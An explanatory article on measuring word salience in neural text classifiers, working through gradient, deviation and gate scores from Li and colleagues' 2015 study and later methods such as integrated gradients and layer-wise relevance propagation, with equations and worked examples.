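# Measuring how much each word matters to a neural text model: gradients, distance from the average word vector, and gates

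## What does it mean for a word to matter to a neural text model?

A neural text model is a neural network that makes a prediction from text, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, combines the lists into one representation of the sentence, and predicts from that representation. Older text classifiers attach weights to features that people can interpret, such as parts of speech or named entities. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2016) contrast these with neural models, whose layers of unlabelled numbers make it unclear how the words combine to give a sentence its meaning. Researchers therefore look for ways to score how much each word matters to the model, a quantity usually called salience.

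Jiwei Li and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford University, with Xinlei Chen and Eduard Hovy of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed three such scores in June 2015. The first uses the gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to a word's numbers. The second uses the distance between a word's numbers and the average over its sentence. The third uses gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that set how much of a signal passes from one part of a network to the next. The four researchers defined salience as the amount a unit "contributes to the final composed meaning", but the three scores measure different things, and understanding the differences requires some knowledge of how the networks work.

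### From words to a prediction

A word vector, or embedding, is the list of numbers that represents a word at a network's input. The method in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) is typical. Every word in the vocabulary gets a column in a large matrix, and the values start as random numbers between −0.0001 and 0.0001. Training then adjusts them, along with the network's other parameters, to reduce prediction errors. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single position in the list, so a score for a whole word has to combine the scores of its separate numbers. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) adds them up.

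Composition builds a phrase or sentence representation from word vectors. The crudest method is to average them, but an average ignores word order. Socher and colleagues tested a model that averaged word vectors, and it classified 32.7% of test sentences correctly into five sentiment classes. Their best model, which combined words along the grammatical structure of the sentence, reached 45.7%.

Recurrent networks take account of word order in a different way, by processing the sentence one word at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, a chapter of their textbook, motivate the design by the fact that language unfolds in time. The network keeps a vector called the hidden state and updates it at each word. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, write the simple version as

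$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{hx}x_t + b_h)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the word at position $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state computed from the words before it. The matrices $W$ and the vector $b_h$ are learned in training, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. For "I hate the movie" the network computes $h_1$ from "I", then $h_2$ from $h_1$ and "hate", and so on up to $h_4$, which represents the whole sentence. The word "hate" can affect $h_4$ only through $h_2$ and $h_3$, and each step multiplies by $W_{hh}$ and applies tanh again. In a long sentence these repeated multiplications can shrink the derivative for an early word almost to zero. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and it makes long-distance connections hard to learn.

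The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases the problem with a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$. The network updates the cell by addition. Levy and colleagues give the standard equations:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_{ch}h_{t-1} + W_{cx}x_t + b_c)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_{ih}h_{t-1} + W_{ix}x_t + b_i)$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{fh}h_{t-1} + W_{fx}x_t + b_f)$$

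$$o_t = \sigma(W_{oh}h_{t-1} + W_{ox}x_t + b_o)$$

$$c_t = i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t + f_t \circ c_{t-1}$$

$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors position by position. The vector $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content that the current word could add to the memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of this content is added. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, so despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything and a value of 0 erases it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

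Suppose one position of the cell holds 0.8, the new content there is −0.5, the forget gate is 0.9 and the input gate is 0.2. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62, so most of the old memory survives and the current word contributes little. Each gate has a separate value for every position, so the cell can keep one number and drop the next. The gates depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current word, so the same word can produce different gate values in different sentences. Li and colleagues print similar equations in their appendix, but they treat the gates as single numbers and never define one of the symbols in the last line.

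An LSTM that runs from left to right can use only the words it has read so far. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second, separate LSTM that reads the sentence in reverse. Arras and colleagues use a version that concatenates the final hidden states of the two LSTMs to represent the sentence.

A last linear layer turns this representation into one number per class, the class score: a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state, plus a constant. With 60 entries and five classes, the layer has 300 weights. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

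$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

With two classes scored 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. The target class is the one whose score we want to explain. Li and colleagues use the sentence's correct label, but any class can serve as the target, and a word's gradient score generally changes with the choice.

### Sensitivity, contribution, distinctness and passage

People who call a word important to a model may mean any of four things: that the output is sensitive to the word, that the word contributed to the output by pushing it towards or away from a class, that the word is distinct from its neighbours, or that much of the word's signal passes through the network to the end.

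Sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate them with an example about money. A model predicts the capital $C$ that two investments will yield in ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

An extra dollar in the second investment adds $10 to the final capital, while an extra dollar in the first adds $1.05. By sensitivity, the second investment matters almost ten times as much. Suppose someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second, so by contribution the first matters more. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs sensitivity, because contribution also reflects how much money is already in each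 investment.

For a text model, sensitivity is the change in the class score when a word vector moves by a tiny amount, divided by the size of the move. The definition needs a vector because the word "hate" can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, but its vector can move any distance in any direction. The gradient score measures sensitivity. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) applies the idea to large language models, defining token-level sensitivity as the expected change in the distribution of a system's outputs per unit of change in a token, as that change shrinks towards zero.

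A word's contribution to a model's score can be positive or negative. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", we would expect "hate" to raise the score for "very negative" and "interesting" to lower it. If the score were equally sensitive to both words, a measure of sensitivity that discards the sign would rank them equally. Measuring contribution also requires a comparison, because the effect of a word's presence depends on what would have been there otherwise. Ancona and colleagues mostly compare with an input of zero. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's place in the prompt but lets any token in the vocabulary fill it. The token's score reflects how much more probable the model's response is with the actual token in that place.

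Li and colleagues define salience in terms of contribution, but none of the three measures from 2015 computes contribution directly. They used the size of the derivative as an approximation, and warned that it is rough and may not suffice where the model is highly non-linear. Several other methods are designed to measure contribution, including gradient × input, which multiplies the derivative by the word vector; occlusion, which blanks out a word and records the change in output; and layer-wise relevance propagation, which shares the output score backwards through the layers until it reaches the words.

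Even a good contribution score leaves out interactions between words. Ancona and colleagues checked whether the scores from five such methods add up, for any group of inputs, to the change in output when that group is removed. They proved that none of the five can pass this test for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot represent interactions. In "not good", for example, the effect of "not" on the sentiment depends on "good", and no way of dividing the total between the two words captures that.

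The deviation score measures how distinct a word is, as the squared distance between its vector and the average vector of its sentence. It uses only the word vectors, so the score does not depend on the target class or word order. To link this distance to importance, Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns to make the vectors of informative words different from the rest, so that these words still stand out after many layers of computation. They restrict the method to models that learn their word vectors from scratch for the task.

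Gate values measure how much of a word's content reaches the network's final memory. Levy and colleagues show that an LSTM's final memory is a weighted sum of everything the network wrote to it, and the weight on each word's content is its input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. A large weight means that the content entered the memory and stayed there, but it may not have affected the prediction. If the last layer gives almost no weight to the memory positions that hold the content, a word can be kept almost in full and still have almost no effect on the class score.

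### The 2015 study and its two versions

The 2015 study tested its measures on sentiment, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank of Socher and colleagues. The treebank contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. A parser broke the sentences into 215,154 phrases, and three human judges rated each phrase by moving a slider between very negative and very positive. Because the judges rated phrases as well as whole sentences, researchers can trace how a sentence's sentiment builds up. Socher and colleagues found that most short phrases are neutral and that strong sentiment tends to appear in longer ones. They grouped the ratings into five classes and set aside 2,210 sentences for testing. A simpler task has only two classes, positive and negative, and omits the neutral sentences, which leaves 1,821 test sentences.

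Li and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, all with word vectors and hidden states of 60 numbers. They gave the networks each phrase as a sequence of words, without its tree structure. The table compares the share of whole sentences that each model classified correctly with the share for the best earlier model, a network that composes phrases along the parse tree.

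| Model | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |
| Tree-based network of Socher and colleagues | 45.7% | 85.4% |

Both LSTMs did better than the tree-based network, although they were given no grammatical information. The better of the two still misclassified more than half of the test sentences on the five-class task. A salience score describes what a model computed, including its mistakes, and Arras and colleagues caution that an explanation can only be as good as the network behind it. They later worked with the bidirectional LSTM from this study and measured somewhat lower accuracies of 46.3% on five classes and 82.9% on two, although the model used for the two-class result was trained on the five-class task.

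The paper exists in two versions. Li and colleagues posted the first, which has all three measures of salience, on the preprint server arXiv in June 2015. They published the second at the June 2016 meeting of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL) in San Diego. The second version keeps the gradient score and the deviation score, which both versions call "variance", and reports the same accuracies. Without giving a reason, it replaces the gate model with an experiment on a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that takes in one text and produces another. Li and colleagues trained this model on four million English sentences to reproduce its input, and used gradients to trace each output word back to the words before it. The NAACL abstract mentions only first-order derivatives as a measure of salience, while the abstract on the arXiv listing still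 names all three measures.

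## How does the gradient score a word?

Li and colleagues adapted the gradient score from work on image classifiers. A network's output depends on its input in a complicated way, but very close to any one input the relation is almost a straight line. The score uses the slope of that line, which gives the effect of each input number.

### A linear model around one input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

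$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters for class $c$. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues used a first-order Taylor expansion. This approximates the network near one image with a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the class score at that image.

Li and colleagues put word vectors in the place of pixels. If $e$ stands for all the numbers in the word vectors of a sentence, then

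$$S_c(e) \approx w(e)^T e + b, \qquad w(e) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

The constant $b$ makes the approximation exact at the sentence itself. The list $w(e)$ has one entry for every number in every word vector, so a four-word sentence with 60 numbers per word yields 240 derivatives. The salience of each number is the absolute value of its derivative:

$$S(e) = |w(e)|$$

Suppose each word vector has only two numbers, and the derivatives of the "very negative" score with respect to the two numbers for "hate" are −1.2 and 0.5. Raising the first number by 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.12, and raising the second by 0.1 increases it by about 0.05. The salience scores are the absolute values of the derivatives, 1.2 and 0.5, so they don't show the direction of the effect. The derivatives predict the change in score reliably only when the vector changes slightly. Replacing "hate" with another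 word changes the vector a lot, so the score may change by a very different amount than they predict.

### How the network computes the derivatives

Back-propagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives for training, also supplies these. In training it finds the derivative of the error with respect to the network's weights. For salience the weights stay fixed, and the calculation continues down to the word vectors. In the simple recurrent network of the previous section, let $v_c$ be the final layer's weights for class $c$ and $T$ the position of the last word. The calculation starts at the last hidden state and moves back one word at a time:

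$$\delta_T = (1 - h_T^2) \circ v_c$$

$$\delta_t = (1 - h_t^2) \circ (W_{hh}^T\,\delta_{t+1})$$

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} = W_{hx}^T\,\delta_t$$

The factor $1 - h_t^2$ is the derivative of tanh, and $\delta_t$ carries the derivative back from the end of the sentence to word $t$. The vanishing gradient problem can give an early word a small score simply because it is far from the end.

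One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for every word at once. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compares the computation this takes with that of occlusion, which needs a separate forward pass for each word it blanks out. For a sentence of $T$ words, the gradient takes on the order of $2T$ steps through the network and occlusion $T^2$, or 40 against 400 for a sentence of 20 words. This efficiency still matters with large language models. *ABLE* (2026), a method that represents each language model by its pattern of token scores, uses gradient × input partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

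### Earlier work on film reviews

Denil, Demiraj and colleagues at Oxford had applied the image method to text before the 2015 study. In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014), they trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and used gradients to pick out the most important sentences. They differentiated the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, using the opposite of the network's prediction as the label. If the network predicted "positive", they computed the loss as though the right answer were "negative".

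The follow-up paper, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), explains how to get a single number for each word. A word can enter the network as a long list with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the matrix of word vectors selects the word's vector. The paper shows that the derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's vector and the gradient with respect to that vector. This dot product is now called gradient × input, though the paper uses its absolute value as the measure of saliency.

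They scored sentences the same way and tested the result with a separate, simpler classifier. Given only the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences, it classified 82.8% of the reviews correctly, compared with 83.0% for full reviews and 73.2% for a random fifth. The top-ranked sentences therefore carried the sentiment, but the experiment did not test the scores of single words.

### From many derivatives to one score per word

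In their sentiment study, Li and colleagues used heatmaps with a separate cell for each dimension of each word, without combining the derivatives. A reader judges by eye which word looks darkest overall. Ranking the words requires a rule for combining the cells, and the choice of rule can change the ranking. Suppose the derivatives for "hate" are again −1.2 and 0.5, and those for "plot" are 0.9 and 0.9.

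| Rule | "hate" | "plot" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | 1.7 | 1.8 | "plot" |
| Length of the gradient (L2 norm) | 1.30 | 1.27 | "hate" |
| Largest absolute value | 1.2 | 0.9 | "hate" |
| Plain sum | −0.7 | 1.8 | "plot" |

The length is the square root of the sum of squares, which is √(1.44 + 0.25) = 1.30 for "hate" and √(0.81 + 0.81) = 1.27 for "plot". Squaring gives extra weight to large entries, so compared with the L1 norm, the L2 norm gives relatively higher scores to words whose gradient is concentrated in a few dimensions than to words whose gradient is spread evenly. The two norms can differ much more with 60 dimensions, where the L1 norm can be anywhere from one to almost eight times the L2 norm.

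Each norm also measures a kind of sensitivity. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the class score can change when the word vector moves a small distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the largest change, per unit, when every number in the vector may move by the same small amount. The largest absolute value is the equivalent when only one number may move. Simonyan and colleagues used this last rule to combine the red, green and blue values of a pixel. None of these movements is more natural than the others in a text model, because real changes to a sentence replace whole words.

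Summing the derivatives keeps their signs, so opposite derivatives cancel. A word with derivatives of 1 and −1 would score zero even though the output is sensitive to both numbers in the word's vector. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the sum among the common options, along with the L2 norm and the dot product. The dot product also keeps a sign, but it comes closer to measuring contribution than to measuring sensitivity.

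Later researchers have not settled on one rule. In 2017 Arras and colleagues summed the squared derivatives, which ranks words in the same order as the L2 norm. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), on detecting hidden triggers planted in language models, uses the L2 norm, while *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the L1 norm as a baseline and cites the 2015 study by Li and colleagues for it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with the L1 norm or the mean absolute value, which give the same ranking because all word vectors in a model have the same number of dimensions. The study's sentiment heatmaps use neither, although its 2016 version averages over dimensions in the sequence-to-sequence experiment.

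Bastings and colleagues also give an example in which the rules produce very different scores. They scored the words of a film review for BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained to classify sentiment. The L2 norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, and gradient × input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names would draw opposite conclusions from the two scores.

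### Class score or loss?

It is also unclear which derivative the 2015 study uses. Li and colleagues define salience as the derivative of the class score but say their heatmaps show the absolute derivative of the loss. The two are related but can rank words differently.

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class $c$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through its derivatives. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's score is $p - 1$, and with respect to any other class's score it is that class's probability. With two classes, the other class $o$ has probability $1 - p$. Adding the effects through both scores gives

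$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla S_c + (1-p)\,\nabla S_o = -(1-p)\,\nabla(S_c - S_o)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the derivatives with respect to the word vectors.

Unlike the class-score gradient, the loss gradient therefore uses the difference between the class scores and multiplies every derivative by $1 - p$. At $p = 0.6$ the multiplier is 0.4, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.01. If the score difference has the same gradient in both cases, every word's score is forty times smaller for the more confident prediction. The multiplier is the same for all words in a sentence, so it cannot change their ranking. But it makes scores from different sentences or networks hard to compare, because a pale heatmap may come from a very confident prediction.

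Denil and colleagues' inverted label avoids most of this shrinkage. When there are two classes and the loss is computed for the one the network did not predict, the multiplier is the probability of the predicted class, which is close to 1 for a confident prediction. Their stated reason for inverting the label was to produce the largest possible loss.

With five classes, as in the main treebank task, the loss gradient compares the true class with a weighted average of the other four, with more weight on the likelier classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested this kind of contrast on nine image classifiers. Changing pixels slightly in the direction of the class-score gradient raised the class score, whereas changing them in the direction of the contrast raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy. The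 contrast is therefore the better choice for explaining why a model chose one class over the others.

Lerma and Lucas also object to the class score because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that amount depends on the input, two networks can produce the same probabilities but have very different class-score gradients. A word that raises every class score equally would look important under the class score but get zero under the loss. Zero is the better answer because the word has no effect on the prediction.

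Simonyan and colleagues preferred the class score to the probability because a class can become more probable merely through a fall in its rivals' scores. They wanted to isolate the evidence for one class, and they got less clear results when they generated images to maximize the probability instead. Tests on text give mixed support. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) joined sentences from different documents and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a document of the predicted class. For a convolutional network sorting posts into 20 topics, gradient × input chose such a word 89% of the time with the class score and 81% with the probability. For one classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, it did so 86% of the time with the class score and 95% with the probability.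 They suggest that a network with only two classes has little need to keep the evidence for each class in its own score.

Differentiating the log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, keeps the contrast and removes the multiplier. With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the class scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this change in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* for a related problem, tracing a language model's answers to the training documents behind them. In one setup, the share of the correct documents that a simple gradient method retrieved rose from 1% to 35%. This gain does not carry over directly to words in a classified sentence, because a sentence classifier makes one prediction and the multiplier shrinks every word's score by the same factor. In the training-document problem, the language model makes a separate prediction for each token, so the multiplier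 varies from token to token and can hide the informative ones.

### Which class to explain

Like Li and colleagues, *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) uses the true class as the target, while Simonyan and colleagues drew their maps for the class that the network ranked highest. The choice makes no difference when the network is right. When it is wrong, the true class's gradient shows which words affect the score of a class the network rejected. For example, one review in the treebank takes a film off the reader's "must-see list", but the bidirectional LSTM labelled it very positive. Arras and colleagues computed the review's word scores for "very negative", the true class. To find out what caused the mistake, one would also need the scores for "very positive".

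The predicted class is the more practical target for a model in use, since new text comes without a correct label. With two classes, targeting the predicted class or the correct one gives the same ranking by either norm if the gradient is of the loss or the log-odds, because switching the target only reverses the gradient's signs and rescales it. If the gradient is of the class score, the ranking can change.

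### The heatmaps for "I hate the movie"

Li and colleagues drew heatmaps of the derivatives for their three networks. For "I hate the movie", all three gave high salience to "hate" and much less to the other words. Salience was more concentrated on "hate" in the LSTM than in the simple recurrent network, and most concentrated in the bidirectional LSTM, where the other words had almost none.

They then tried "I hate the movie that I saw last night", which has seven words after "hate". All three networks classified it correctly, and "hate" still stood out in each heatmap, so the gradient had not vanished while passing back through the sentence. The simple recurrent network again spread its salience more widely, including to words unrelated to sentiment.

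Li and colleagues attribute the sharper focus of the two LSTMs to their gates, which can keep irrelevant content out of the memory. This is plausible, but the heatmaps cannot establish it, because an LSTM also differs from a simple recurrent network in its memory cell and Li and colleagues did not test the gates separately. The position of "hate" may also have helped the bidirectional LSTM. It is the second word in both sentences, so the half of the network that reads in reverse processes it one step before the end.

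The evidence is also thin. Li and colleagues chose the sentences because each has a clear sentiment word, and they report no measure of how concentrated the salience is. Arras and colleagues list the study among those that relied only on looking at a few selected heatmaps. This part of the study included only one other sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", and the simple recurrent network's heatmap for it highlighted the wrong clause.

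## When does the gradient mislead, and what repairs it?

Li and colleagues found that the simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, even though its heatmap highlighted only the second clause. When they tested "though the plot is interesting" alone, the network confidently labelled it positive, so the negative prediction must have come from the first clause, despite that clause's low scores.

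Li and colleagues doubted that a vanishing gradient was the cause, because the network had clearly used the first clause. But information can survive in a recurrent network after its gradient has vanished. Suppose the network updates one number in its hidden state by the rule $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$, and "hate" has pushed that number to 0.995. Applying the rule again gives 0.995, so the number stays the same through the seven remaining words and can still decide the label. But each step multiplies the derivative by 3 × (1 − 0.995²), or about 0.03, so after seven steps less than a billionth of it is left.

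Distance from the end is not enough to cause this. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", seven words also follow "hate", but the same network's gradient for "hate" stood out. The derivative depends on the hidden-state values that the whole sentence produces. Li and colleagues did not trace the derivative through those values, so the example shows only how such a heatmap could arise.

The heatmaps discard the sign, so the words in the second clause may instead score high because they lower the "very negative" score.

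### Restoring the sign

Arras and colleagues encountered the same problem in 2017 when they squared the derivatives of the bidirectional LSTM. The words "thrilling" and "master" got fairly high scores when the target class was "very negative", as did "difficult" when the target class was "very positive".

Gradient × input restores the sign by multiplying each derivative by the matching component of the word vector and adding the products. Suppose the derivatives of the "very negative" score are (−1.2, 0.5) for "hate" and (0.9, 0.9) for "interesting", and the word vectors are (−0.8, 0.4) and (−0.7, −0.5). The sums of absolute derivatives are almost the same, 1.7 and 1.8. The dot products are 1.16 and −1.08, so "hate" counts for the class and "interesting" counts against it.

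In a linear model, the dot product of the gradient and a word's vector is exactly what the word adds to the score, but in a neural network it is only a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if you replaced the word's vector with zeros.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A function is saturated where it has levelled off, so small changes to the input have little effect. For example, $S = \tanh(3x)$ is saturated at $x = 1$, where the output is 0.995 and the gradient is about 0.03. Gradient × input is also about 0.03, because $x$ is 1. Setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output from 0.995 to 0, so both scores miss almost all of the input's contribution.

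Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a similar example in which the gradient is exactly zero. They argue that if an input differs from a reference input in one feature, and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradients fail this requirement. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input:

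$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For $\tanh(3x)$ with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 3 at the start of the line, 0.54 halfway along and 0.03 at the end. Its average is 0.995, which is the full change in output. With many inputs, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input, a property called completeness.

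In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the total each time. In the tanh example, their sum gives 0.92 with 20 points and 0.99 with 300. An LSTM translation system needed between 100 and 1,000 points. Each point requires its own gradient, so the method takes far more computation than a single gradient.

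They also applied it to a network that predicts the type of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring phrases made sense, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. The scores showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, an accidental pattern that a developer would want to know about.

The baseline is harder to justify for text than for images. A black image is a valid input with nothing in it, but the vocabulary has no equivalent blank word. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input to a text network. The points between it and a real sentence aren't sentences either, so the average includes gradients at inputs unlike any in the training data.

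Zero also has no fixed meaning in a network's vector space. Suppose we add the same constant to every word vector and adjust the first layer's bias to cancel the effect. Each sentence then has the same output and gradients as before. But gradient × input changes because the vectors have changed, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline can change because zero now represents a different input.

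Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with axioms that they believed only their method satisfied. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of alternatives. These results support the formula for a given baseline, but the choice of baseline needs a separate argument.

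### Interactions between words

Completeness does not solve the problem that "not good" poses for word scores. Let $g$ be 1 if "good" is present and $n$ be 1 if "not" is present, and let the positive score be

$$S = g(1 - 2n)$$

"Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −1. The methods divide the score of "not good" as follows:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
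| Gradient × input | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Occlusion | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Occlusion gives "good" −1 because removing it from "not good" raises the score from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives it 0 because its positive effect near the baseline cancels its negative effect near the full phrase. Only the integrated gradients values add up to the actual score. But none of the three rows shows that "good" is positive by itself and that "not" reverses it. The second derivative with respect to both words, −2, captures the reversal, but it describes the pair rather than either word.

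Complete methods can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the smaller input. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective and say that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs.

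### What happens when the low-scoring words go

If low-scoring words are unimportant, deleting them should leave a shorter text for which the prediction still makes sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure called input reduction. They scored each word by gradient × input, deleted the lowest-scoring word, and repeated both steps for as long as the prediction stayed the same. To help find the shortest results, they searched over several candidate deletions at each step.

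They applied it to models for three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The texts shrank to an average of about two words. One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model gave the same correct answer when only "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did worse on the shortened texts; on the paragraph questions, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 81 to 32 out of 100.

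Another question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph described the practice sites of both teams. "Broncos" had the lowest gradient score, so the procedure deleted it first. A human reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model kept its answer and its confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this failure to the model. Its confidence hardly depended on "Broncos", so the low score was correct. A heatmap that looks wrong to a person may accurately describe a model that relies on the wrong words.

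Other results do count against the scores. Feng and colleagues also drew heatmaps by removing one word at a time and recording the drop in the model's confidence. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they deleted one unimportant word. So even a score that is correct for the original sentence can be useless for predicting what happens after a small edit. This instability affects occlusion as well as gradients, because both start from one fixed sentence.

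Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be uncertain about the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the average length of the reduced questions about paragraphs rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement. Researchers have also made gradients less reliable on purpose, by training models whose gradients highlight irrelevant words while their predictions stay almost the same.

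### Comparing layers and networks

Researchers also use gradients to measure how strongly a word affects the hidden states of each layer, but the sizes of these gradients can't be compared between layers. If we multiply every output of one layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the network makes the same predictions, but the gradients of that layer's output are ten times larger. *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows a gradient map in which the third layer stands out only because its parameters are large.

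One proposed method measures how much information about each word a hidden state keeps. It adds random noise to the word vectors and learns how much noise each word can take before the hidden state changes noticeably. If a word can take a lot of noise, the hidden state keeps little information about it. The method divides the change in the hidden state by the hidden state's variance, so multiplying a layer by ten doesn't affect the result.

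In one test, they trained an LSTM to reverse short sequences of letters, where a good map should show the letters in reverse order. Their measure showed this pattern clearly, gradients showed it less clearly, and layer-wise relevance propagation showed no clear pattern. Unlike the gradient of a class score, though, their measure reflects what information a layer keeps, which can include information that doesn't affect the prediction.

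The objection is less serious for the 2015 comparison of three networks, because rescaling affects every word in a sentence equally and so cannot make one network's salience more concentrated on "hate" than another's.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the target class's score backwards through the layers. It handles both the sign and saturation in a single backward pass, without a path of intermediate inputs. Bach and colleagues introduced the method for image networks in 2015, and Arras and colleagues extended it to LSTMs in 2017.

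Most units in a network compute a weighted sum, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. LRP divides the relevance $R_j$ of such a unit in proportion to what each input added to the sum. In the form that Arras and colleagues gave in 2019, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Suppose two inputs add 6 and −2 to a unit with value 4 and relevance 2. The first gets 6/4 × 2 = 3 and the second gets −2/4 × 2 = −1, so the total is still 2. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and matters when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because the shares can then become very large. If the bias $b_j$ contributes to the sum, it also takes a share of the relevance, and that share is not assigned to any word.

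LRP passes relevance straight through a function such as tanh, which is how it avoids saturation. In $S = \tanh(3x)$ at $x = 1$, all of the output's relevance of 0.995 reaches $x$.

An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, which requires another rule. For a product of a gate and a signal, Arras and colleagues give the gate zero relevance and the signal all of it:

$$z_j = z_g \cdot z_s, \qquad R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

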